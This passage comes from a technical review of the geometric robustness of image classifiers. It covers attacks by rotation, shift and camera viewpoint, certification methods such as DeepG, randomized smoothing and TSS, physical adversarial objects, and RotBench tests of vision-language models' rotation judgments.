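Knowing the defence helps the attacker, but averaging still adds about five points of accuracy in the worst-case row. However, even without being adapted to the defence, AutoAttack lowers accuracy to 49.8%, below the 51.0% that the informed attackers reached together. An informed AutoAttack would probably lower it further, so the lasting gain over 44.1% could be small.

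Some of the paper's larger gains were not measured against an informed attacker. An MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, went from 0.03% to 65.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with no adversarial training. Lao and colleagues do not present that figure as a worst case. It is well above what their adversarially trained networks achieve against informed attackers, so it more likely reflects an ineffective attack than a robust network.

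They also count the time and memory the informed attack needs as an advantage. With PGD, the attack takes eight times as long, and on a larger network it needs 10.6 gigabytes of memory for a single photograph, compared with 0.35 for ordinary inference. That would deter a casual attacker, but many graphics cards have this much memory. An attacker could also use less memory by processing a few copies at a time, but the attack would take longer.

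Small rotations can replace the shifts, though they are usually less effective. On ImageNet, 49 shifted copies raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD from 8.5% to 21.2% at a budget of 8/255, while rotations at the same setting raised it to 15.2%. The feature maps line up less well after a rotation, partly because convolution is not equivariant to rotation and partly because rotating an image requires interpolation.

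### What the benchmarks score

Judging by the standard tests, attention does not seem to have moved from pixel noise to structured change. RobustBench ranks networks on l-infinity and l2 attacks, which leave every pixel in place, and on common corruptions, which are fixed kinds of image damage. The corruptions cover a broader range of changes, but no attacker chooses them to suit the network.

The CIFAR-10 set that Wang and colleagues used has 19 types of corruption, mostly noise, blur, weather and changes of brightness or colour, and none is a rotation or a shift. The closest to a spatial attack is "elastic transform", which bends the picture at random. A network can therefore lead any of RobustBench's rankings without anyone having tested it on an image rotated by 10 degrees.

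Broader tests include spatial changes among several kinds of attack. In 2018, Brown and colleagues made rotations and shifts one of their three warm-up attacks. In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced *MultiRobustBench*, which ranks defended networks on nine kinds of attack, including lp noise, spatial transformations and colour changes. All 16 defended networks they tested did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging kind and strength of attack for each network.

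Such tests have not become routine, even where they would be most relevant. Wang, Krumtünger, Lao and their colleagues build rotations or shifts into their defences, but all three groups judge the results mainly by pixel attacks. Tests of worst-case shifts appear in the work on aliasing, such as Michaeli and Soudry's 13 by 13 grid, but they measure how well an architecture handles movement and remain separate from the rankings of robust networks.

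## 2019 to 2026: proving that no rotation or shift in a range changes the answer

The robust accuracies reported so far come from attacks, so they are only upper limits, even when the attack is a grid search. Engstrom and colleagues tried angles 2 degrees apart, so a network that classified a photograph correctly at 4 and 6 degrees could still fail at 5. A finer grid narrows the gaps but always leaves some angles untested.

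Closing the gaps requires a proof that covers the whole range. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which such a proof succeeds and the answer is correct. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and at most as high as accuracy under attack.

### Movements that a tester can simply list

Whole-pixel shifts are the easy case because a computer can check them one by one. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction produce only 49 images, and if the network classifies all of them correctly, that proves no shift in this range changes the answer. The same method works for longer shifts, though it takes more computation. There are about 31,400 whole-pixel shifts with a straight-line distance of at most 100 pixels, which is still few enough to check.

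Rotations also produce a finite number of images if the program copies the nearest pixel instead of interpolating, because each output pixel then changes at only a finite number of angles. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) cites an earlier system for rotations with nearest-pixel copying, which certified rotations of up to 2 degrees on ImageNet and took 714 seconds per image. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change continuously with the angle, so no finite list can contain every possible image.

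### DeepG: bounding every pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, a system that handles a whole range of angles at once. It splits the range into shorter intervals and, within each one, bounds every pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle.

Earlier work had used flat lines, at the lowest and highest values the pixel could take. Flat bounds ignore how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel brightens steadily from 0 to 1 as an image rotates, while another darkens from 1 to 0. Their sum is always 1. Sloped lines preserve that sum, but flat bounds allow any sum from 0 to 2, so the proof has to cover many images that no rotation produces.

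To find a lower line, DeepG evaluates the pixel at a few random angles and fits a line as closely as possible below those values. Balunović and colleagues work through an example for one pixel of an MNIST digit, with angles φ from 0 to 0.785 radians (45 degrees):

| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| First line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
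| Corrected line, 0.97 − 0.90φ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The first line is a valid bound at the five sampled angles but not at every angle. At an angle of 0, it would require a pixel value of at least 1.07, which is brighter than white.

DeepG therefore calculates how far the line can rise above the pixel's true value. It first calculates a limit on how fast the gap between them can change. If the gap changes by at most 0.1 per degree, it stays within 0.05 of its midpoint value throughout an interval 1 degree wide. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest possible gap until it knows the maximum to within a chosen tolerance. In the example, the maximum is 0.08 and the tolerance is 0.02, so DeepG lowers the whole line by 0.10.

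A separate program, DeepPoly, then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer. It ends with a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other label's score. If the correct label scores at least 4 and no other label can score more than 3, the proof is complete for that interval. If another label's upper bound is 5, the result is inconclusive, because the network may fail at some angle or the bounds may be too loose.

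Balunović and colleagues tested small networks on 100 random images per dataset, leaving out any that the network misclassified without an attack. The attack tried 100 random movements per image. The last three columns are shares of the remaining images:

| Dataset and movement | Natural accuracy | Attack succeeds | Certified, flat bounds | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
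| MNIST, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shearing up to 2% | 68.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |

For CIFAR-10 rotations, all but 1.4% of the images have either a proof or a successful attack. As a share of all images, certified accuracy is 62.5% and accuracy under attack is 63.5%, so the true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Combined movements leave many more images undecided. With rotation and shearing, about 40% have neither a proof nor a successful attack.

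A network trained to resist shifts was not necessarily easy to certify. After an MNIST network was trained with random shifts, the attack fooled it on only 4.0% of digits, but DeepG could certify just 46.5%. Adding PGD training raised the certified share to 77.0%, although PGD training alone had only cut the attack's success rate from 52.0% to 45.5%. Balunović and colleagues explain that loose bounds on a moved image act like noise in the pixel values, so a network that tolerates pixel noise is easier to certify.

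The proofs were slow. Fischer and colleagues report that DeepG took 35 seconds per image for the MNIST rotations and 263 seconds for the shifts. For a larger CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, proofs for rotations of only 2 degrees took almost nine minutes per image.

### From minutes to seconds

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, cut most of that computing time. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, computes the same kind of bounds as DeepG. They proved that the best line always touches at least one sampled value, so a short formula can replace the general-purpose optimiser. The tool also divides each interval into equal pieces at the start instead of splitting it step by step, which lets a graphics processor handle all the pixels in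 parallel.

They compared the two tools on the networks from the DeepG paper, using 100 images for each test:

| Dataset and movement | Natural accuracy | Certified, both tools | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 210.7 s | 0.4 s |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel each way | 99% | 98% | 460.9 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,389.7 s | 7.6 s |

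Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor that was slower than the one used in its original tests. With fewer samples per interval, Super-DeepG's time on CIFAR-10 fell further, to 1.9 seconds.

Every correctly classified MNIST digit now has a proof for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Splitting the range more finely raises the share of images certified, from 86% with 6-degree intervals to 98% with 1-degree intervals for both tools. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead replaced each straight line with several connected pieces. Cohen and colleagues report that this certifies 91% with 6-degree intervals but takes 28.3 seconds per image.

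Cruder bounds can be even faster to compute. The tool FGV uses flat bounds on very short intervals and takes only 0.002 seconds per MNIST digit. However, it works best on networks trained for it, and it reached only 23% on the CIFAR-10 network in the table.

Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network with no special training for movement.

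Proofs now also cover camera movements that change the perspective. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) certified 61% of MNIST cases and 69% of CIFAR-10 cases when the camera rolls by up to 5 degrees, which simply rotates the picture. When the camera pitches up or down by the same amount, the figures drop to 5% and 10%. For networks that read traffic signs, the method certified no cases under any movement. The paper attributes this to fragile networks, but 178 of the traffic-sign checks ran out of time, so the verifier's limits may also have contributed. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends such proofs to networks that control a system from images in which several objects can move in different ways.

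### Smoothing over angles: the ideal case

Fischer and colleagues change how the network classifies an image instead of analysing its layers. Their method extends randomized smoothing, which already gave guarantees against pixel noise. The smoothed classifier rotates the image by angles drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and returns the label that the network gives most often. Engstrom and colleagues had used a similar vote as a defence, but without a proof.

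Suppose an attacker first rotates the image by γ degrees. If successive rotations simply add up, the random angles are now centred on γ instead of 0, and nothing else has changed. Let p be a lower bound on the probability of the correct label before the attack. In the worst case, all the angles at which the network fails lie on the side towards which the attacker turns the image. Even then, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer as long as

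$$|\gamma| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

With σ = 10 degrees and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the guarantee covers rotations up to 12.8 degrees. The worst case is a network that is right at every angle below 12.8 degrees and wrong at every angle above it. An attacker who rotates the image by 12.8 degrees moves the centre of the distribution to that angle, so the correct label gets half the votes.

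The program cannot compute p exactly, so it estimates it from samples. If the network is right on all 200 random rotations of an image, p is at least 0.977 with 99% confidence, and the guarantee covers 20 degrees. Because the guarantee depends on this estimate, there is up to a 1% chance that the samples were unusually favourable and the certificate is wrong.

### Why two rotations are not one

The argument fails for real images because two interpolated movements in a row can give a different image from the single movement they sum to. The stripes from the first section turn grey when shifted by half a pixel and stay grey when shifted back, although the two shifts sum to zero. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem with rotation, where rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30.

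The simplest response is to ignore the difference, which gives a defence but no certificate. Fischer and colleagues found that this raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 26% to 85% on images rotated by the worst of 100 random angles of up to 30 degrees. However, they seem to have picked those angles to fool the original network, not the smoothed one.

For a certificate, they add a second layer of smoothing inside the first. E is an upper limit on the l2 distance between the image rotated twice and the image rotated once. If the inner classifier gives the same answer for any pixel change up to E, the ideal argument applies again. Adding random noise to the pixels gives the inner classifier this stability, with the same formula as for angles. On CIFAR-10, E was 0.55 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the network had to be right on about 97% of the noisy copies (0.3 × 1.83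 = 0.55).

This is a demanding condition, and it is also expensive to check. With 200 rotations and 15,000 noisy copies of each, one CIFAR-10 image takes 3 million classifications, or almost six minutes. Certified accuracy for rotations of up to 30 degrees was 85% on MNIST but only 25% on CIFAR-10. (These are corrected figures, because a bug had affected the published ones.)

The scope of the guarantee depends on how E is obtained. For the figures above, Fischer and colleagues estimated E from training images and found that the estimate held for at least 99% of images. On ImageNet, they sampled only ten attack angles per image to estimate the error, so those certificates formally hold only against random attacks.

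Fischer and colleagues can also calculate E from the attacked image alone, by working out bounds on every original that could have produced it. DeepG starts from the unaltered image, so it can show that a network is reliable on a test set, but it cannot be used by someone who receives only a rotated photograph. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, they could certify 81% of the attacked images as having the same label as their originals.

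### TSS: turning a grid into a proof

Li and colleagues handle rotation differently. They smooth only over pixel noise and test a grid of angles. At each grid angle α_i, the smoothed classifier's answer is safe within an l2 distance R of the rotated image. If x_α is the image rotated by α, the whole range is safe when

$$\max_{\alpha}\,\min_i\,\|x_\alpha - x_{\alpha_i}\|_2 < R.$$

Every rotated image has to be close enough to one that the classifier has already classified correctly. This condition covers the rotations between grid points, which an ordinary grid search leaves untested, making its result inconclusive.

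To check the condition, TSS measures the distances on a much finer grid and adds an allowance for how much they can change between grid points. On CIFAR-10, it used 556 main angles with 200 finer ones in each gap, or about 111,000 in total. It runs the slow smoothed classifier only at the main angles and just compares images at the rest, which takes less than two seconds.

Both groups black out everything outside a central circle because rotation pushes the corners out of the frame. The certificates therefore apply to a classifier whose input images have blacked-out corners.

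If a mirror image fills the borders, two whole-pixel shifts in a row equal one shift by their sum, so TSS smooths over the shift itself. It certified 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images for shifts of up to 20 pixels.

*DeformRS* (2021) extends smoothing from single movements such as rotation to flow fields. Such guarantees can be narrower than they sound, because if the random noise is independent for every displacement, the formula limits the combined l2 length of all the displacements. Shifting an MNIST image by one pixel moves 784 pixels by 1 each, which already gives a combined length of 28.

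### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Li and colleagues tested their smoothed networks with attacks adapted to them, over the same ranges as the proofs, and attacked ordinary networks for comparison:

| Dataset and movement | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
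| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, resizing by up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For rotations, the proven accuracy is within 8 percentage points of the accuracy under attack, so the robust accuracy of these networks is known fairly precisely. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smoothed networks are much more robust than ordinary ones at the wider angles.

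On ImageNet, the smoothed network that carries the guarantee does no better under rotation attacks than the ordinary one, and clearly worse under resizing. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 training kept 52.8% accuracy there under grid search, even though their attacker could shift the photographs as well as rotate them. The tests differ in other ways, but someone who accepts evidence from attacks can probably use a far more accurate network than someone who needs a proof.

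The certificates also differ in strength. DeepG and Super-DeepG give deterministic guarantees, whereas a TSS certificate holds with 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues exclude smoothing from their comparison because they need deterministic guarantees.

Smoothing is still the only one of these approaches with results on full-size ImageNet photographs under bilinear interpolation. *GSmooth* (2022) called the performance of deterministic methods on realistic datasets unsatisfactory. Super-DeepG improves speed and scale, but it proves robustness for only 18% of TinyImageNet images, under rotations of at most 5 degrees.

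## 2017 to 2026: rotated objects, camera viewpoints and vision-language models

When a camera moves around a solid object, new surfaces come into view and others disappear. Rotating or bending a flat photograph can't reproduce this. At first, camera movement was a problem for attackers because it spoiled the pixel changes they had computed.

### Printed attacks and a moving camera

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed images altered by pixel attacks, photographed the prints almost straight on with a phone, and found that the photographs still fooled a classifier. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks would not work on a passing car, whose camera would view a road sign from many distances and angles.

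They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures and altered them so that YOLO, a program that finds objects in a scene, would miss the sign. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them again from two distances, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away. YOLO detected these shares of the printed signs:

| Attack | From 0.5 metres | From 1.5 metres |
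|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Multi-step fast gradient sign | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

From 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. But it already missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the attacks had little room to reduce detection further. At half a metre, the multi-step attack cut detection by more than half.

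Lu and colleagues also altered signs to fool a traffic-sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns, and some of these attacks still worked from farther away. With the fast gradient sign method, the recognition rate for altered signs was 47% at half a metre and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% for unaltered signs. They concluded that each attack works best at a particular distance.

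None of the three attacks accounted for camera movement. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought, such examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Expectation over transformation

An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included the camera's movements in the attacker's optimisation problem. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for one altered input x′ that works on average over many random transformations τ:

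$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\log P(l \mid \tau(x')) - \lambda\,\|\mathrm{LAB}(\tau(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(\tau(x))\|_2\Big].$$

The first term is the log probability of the target label l after the transformation. The second penalises visible changes, measured in LAB, a colour space where equal distances correspond to roughly equal colour differences as people see them. Each step of the attack samples new transformations, averages the gradients across them and adjusts x′.

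The logarithm favours inputs that work from every side. Suppose an altered object gets a target probability of 0.99 from the front but only 0.01 from the left and right. Its average log probability is −3.07. An object that gets 0.6 from all three directions averages −0.51, so the attack selects it, even though its best view gives a lower probability.

For a solid object, x is its texture (the colour pattern on its surface) and τ renders the object in a random pose. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant. The attack gets these weights from the rendering software and uses them to pass the classifier's gradient back to the texture. For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise, lighting changes and the printer's colour errors.

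They attacked Inception-v3 with randomly chosen target labels. For 1,000 flat images, the classifier gave the target label after 96.4% of random rotations, shifts, rescalings and changes of brightness or noise. In simulation, 200 altered textures for ten 3D objects produced the target label in 83.4% of random poses. The 3D objects needed changes about a hundred times larger, measured by colour distance, than the flat images did.

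Athalye and colleagues then had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed in colour and took 100 photographs of each from a variety of viewpoints:

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects. It classified the turtle as a rifle in about four out of five photographs, although one caption in the paper describes this as happening at every viewpoint.

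The attack changes only the turtle's colours, not its shape, so it is still close to a pixel attack, but one made to survive movement. Its success refuted the suggestion that a change of view would defeat such attacks in general. In December 2017, three of the four researchers behind the stop-sign study reversed their position in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They reported physical objects that fooled the detectors YOLO and Faster RCNN, although the attack needed large changes.

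### Strike (with) a Pose

An attacker can also change only an object's position, leaving its colours alone. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought about 100 detailed 3D models, kept the 30 most realistic (20 vehicles and ten street objects, such as a traffic light) and rendered each on a plain background. Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the renderings from familiar viewpoints and 77% of real ImageNet photographs, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

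A pose has six parameters, three for position and three for rotation (yaw, pitch and roll). Alcorn and colleagues drew poses at random from the full range of rotations and a wide range of positions. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these poses.

No attacker chose the poses behind that figure, but they are hardly ordinary variation either, since a bus is as likely to be upside down as upright. The poses also include distant objects that look small, and the network's correct answers were concentrated among objects near the camera. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the misclassified images, but that leaves open how many they cannot. They also consider classifying an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

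Their test of small movements is more informative. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random new values. They recorded the smallest change that caused an error, then took the median over the starting poses and then over the 30 objects. The medians were 8.02 degrees for pitch, 9.17 for roll and 10.31 for yaw. Moving the object two pixels sideways, or changing the area of its bounding box by 5.4%, was also typically enough to cause an error.

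The figure of 8 degrees is therefore a typical value, and some objects failed after smaller turns. A finer search would probably lower it, since 100 random angles around a full circle are on average 3.6 degrees apart. But many of the starting poses may already have been unusual views that the network barely recognised, so the result does not mean that turning an upright bus by 8 degrees usually changes its label.

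In a separate experiment, Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses as an attacker would. For each object, they picked 50 wrong labels and looked for poses that would produce them, starting from the best of 300 random poses. Further random search produced the target label in 78% of runs, and a gradient search did so in 92%. The gradient search estimated each slope by moving a parameter slightly in both directions and comparing the losses.

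This seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, who found gradients a poor guide to the worst rotation or shift of a flat image. But the gradient search also had more images to work with, because both searches ran for 100 steps and each gradient step needed 18 renderings, while a random step needs only one. The gradient search needed that many because it described a pose with nine numbers, using a sine and a cosine for each angle.

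Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence fooled AlexNet too. This is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses of these objects. More strikingly, 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled the detector YOLOv3, which was trained on a different set of photographs.

Training on the misclassified poses lowered AlexNet's error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. The error rate was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same categories. The network had mostly learned what the 30 training objects look like from unusual angles.

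### ViewFool: searching a learned scene

The rendered buses were digital models with no exact real-world counterpart. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) looked for viewpoints from which a classifier would misidentify a real object. They first took about 100 pictures of the object and used them to train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns the colour and density at every point of a scene.

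To compute a pixel, the NeRF follows a ray from the camera and combines the colours c of the points along it:

$$C = \sum_i a_i\,c_i \prod_{j<i}(1-a_j),$$

where a_i is the share of light that point i blocks. If the first point blocks half the light and has a brightness of 0.8, and the next blocks all of it and has a brightness of 0.2, the pixel gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The NeRF can do this for any camera position, including ones from which nobody took a picture.

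ViewFool then searches over the camera's three rotation angles and three displacements, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable to people. A single bad viewpoint would be of little use, because nobody can place a hand-held camera exactly, and the NeRF's images differ slightly from real ones. The attack therefore looks for a whole distribution p of viewpoints v:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(w,R(v),y)\big] + \lambda\,H(p).$$

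R(v) is the image from viewpoint v, and H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink towards a single viewpoint. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the yaw angle grew from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees.

Computing gradients through the NeRF would take more than 300 gigabytes of memory for one 400 by 400 image, so ViewFool samples 50 viewpoints per step, queries the classifier with the image rendered from each, and moves the distribution towards viewpoints with higher losses. This requires only query access to the classifier. If one sampled view is 10 degrees to the left with a loss of 3 and another is 10 degrees to the right with a loss of 1, the average of the two movements, weighted by loss, points left, so the centre of the distribution moves left.

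The main test used 100 synthetic objects, so that Dong and colleagues could compare the NeRF's images with exact renderings of the original models. Error rates were:

| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Views used to train the NeRF | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Random views within the limits | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Views drawn from ViewFool's distribution | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF image | 98% | 92% |
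| Centre of the distribution, original object | 91% | 88% |

Even without an attacker, random views fooled the ResNet about half the time. The search raised the fooling rate by about 35 percentage points for both networks.

For the physical test, Dong and colleagues filmed eight real objects from around the viewpoints that ViewFool had found. The ResNet misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of them, including a pineapple, a keyboard and a shoe. It recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame. An orange looks much the same from all sides, and Alcorn and colleagues had found that networks recognise ball-like objects far more reliably.

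Dong and colleagues also collected 10,000 of the synthetic images into a benchmark called ImageNet-V and tested 40 classifiers on it. Most scored between 70% and 80% on natural views, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. Networks adversarially trained against pixel attacks did not do well either. The search for bad viewpoints had targeted a ResNet-50, so the other networks' scores show how well those viewpoints transfer. A search aimed at each network would probably lower its score.

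### Training on bad viewpoints

ViewFool did not include a defence, but the same group published one the following year in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The defence puts the viewpoint search inside the min-max problem of PGD training. An object can have several separate regions of viewpoints that cause misclassification, so the paper's attack, GMVFool, uses a mixture of up to 15 distributions instead of ViewFool's one.

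Repeating the full search for every object in every round of training would be too slow. After the first round, the method updates only one object per category at a time. It also lets objects share their bad viewpoints, because those of one sofa tend to fool the network on other sofas too. The training set contained nine synthetic objects from each of 100 ImageNet categories, and the researchers tested on a tenth object from each:

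| Training | ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50, GMVFool | ViT-B/16, GMVFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| With common views of the objects | 85.8% | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| With random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| With adversarial views | 85.7% | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Random views alone provided about half of the gain for the ResNet and 70% of it for the transformer, although Ruan and colleagues stress their limits. Accuracy on new objects was far higher than in the study by Alcorn and colleagues. One likely reason is that the network was trained on nine objects per category instead of one, although the two studies also used different networks and ranges of poses.

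The gains on real images are much smaller. In videos of everyday objects, the adversarially trained ResNet did between 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points better than the ordinary one, depending on the object. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, adversarial training raised accuracy from 35.9% to 37.4%. Nobody chose the variation in these tests to fool the network. The small gains suggest that most of what the network learned about synthetic objects on plain backgrounds did not carry over to real scenes.

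Ruan and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+, with about 100,000 images. The best network without viewpoint training scored 29.4% on it, and their own transformer scored 75.5%. The comparison probably favours the transformer, since the benchmark appears to show the same 1,000 synthetic objects used to train it. A companion paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), added ViewRS, a method for certifying robustness within a range of viewpoints.

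### Asking a model which way up an image is

A vision-language model answers questions about images, so a tester can ask it directly whether a picture is rotated. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) did this in *RotBench* with 350 photographs of people, everyday scenes and landscapes. They cropped each photograph to a square, so that its shape would not reveal the rotation, and showed it in four orientations. The model had to pick the rotation from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

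The table gives the accuracy on the 50 photographs that people also judged. Angles are counter-clockwise, and the years are those of the models:

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 (2025) | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |
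| GPT-4o (2024) | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 100% | 25% | 48% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the scores may not describe current systems. The human score comes from only three computer science students, one of whom is an author of the paper. They also helped select the photographs, but only two were rejected, so the selection can't account for much of the gap.

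A high score on upright images is weak evidence that a model can detect rotation, because a model that always answers "upright" gets 100%. Qwen gives that answer for almost all upside-down images. On the larger set of 300 photographs, Llama 3.2 11B recognised only 28% of the upright ones.

Sideways images are the hardest. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether such images had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. It answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 images turned that way and for 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answers gave almost no information about the direction. GPT-5 did much better on this question, but still struggled to choose among all four orientations because it also confused sideways images with upright or upside-down ones.

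Captions, depth maps and step-by-step reasoning did not help reliably. Voting across rotated copies of an image worked better for GPT-4o. Niu and colleagues turned each image by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked for the rotation of each copy, subtracted the added angle from each answer and took the most common result. Whatever the starting orientation, one copy is upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o usually gets those two right. Its accuracy on 270° images rose from 21% to 86%. The method takes four queries per image, and the possible angles must be known in advance.

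Fine-tuning Qwen on 1,000 other photographs raised its accuracy on upside-down images to about 80%. Accuracy on the two sideways orientations oscillated during training, rising on one as it fell on the other.

RotBench tests whether these models can identify an image's rotation, so it does not show whether they recognise what is in the image. A model may recognise a man lying on a couch and still give the wrong angle, and a network whose output is perfectly invariant to rotation could never report the angle. For Alcorn and Dong and their colleagues, an error meant that the network called a shoe or a school bus something else. Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel tests of open-CLIP come closer to measuring that kind of error, since they checked whether the label changed.

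RotBench does not involve an attacker either. It uses four fixed rotations and does not search for the most damaging one. Niu and colleagues point out that cameras usually tilt by arbitrary angles, which could make the task harder. They mention robot arms with moving cameras as a possible application, but they tested only still photographs.

### Whether a network uses the same evidence

A classifier can also keep its answer after a rotation but base it on a different part of the image. Jiao, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026) using attribution, which estimates which parts of an image a prediction depends on. If a classifier recognises a dog by its muzzle, the attribution should still mark the muzzle after the image is flipped or rotated, a property called equivariance.

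Their method divides an image into regions and repeatedly adds the region that best supports the prediction, stopping when the chosen regions are nearly enough on their own. This gives an ordered list, such as the muzzle first and an ear second. The method then transforms the image and trains the network to rank the matching regions in the same order.

Jiao and colleagues tested ordinary image classifiers designed between 2016 and 2022, but no vision-language models. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet categories, a measure of attribution stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27. On the full ImageNet, average accuracy on transformed images rose by only 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by up to 0.30 points. The transformations were ordinary flips and rotations, with no search for the worst one, so these small accuracy gains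 are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.
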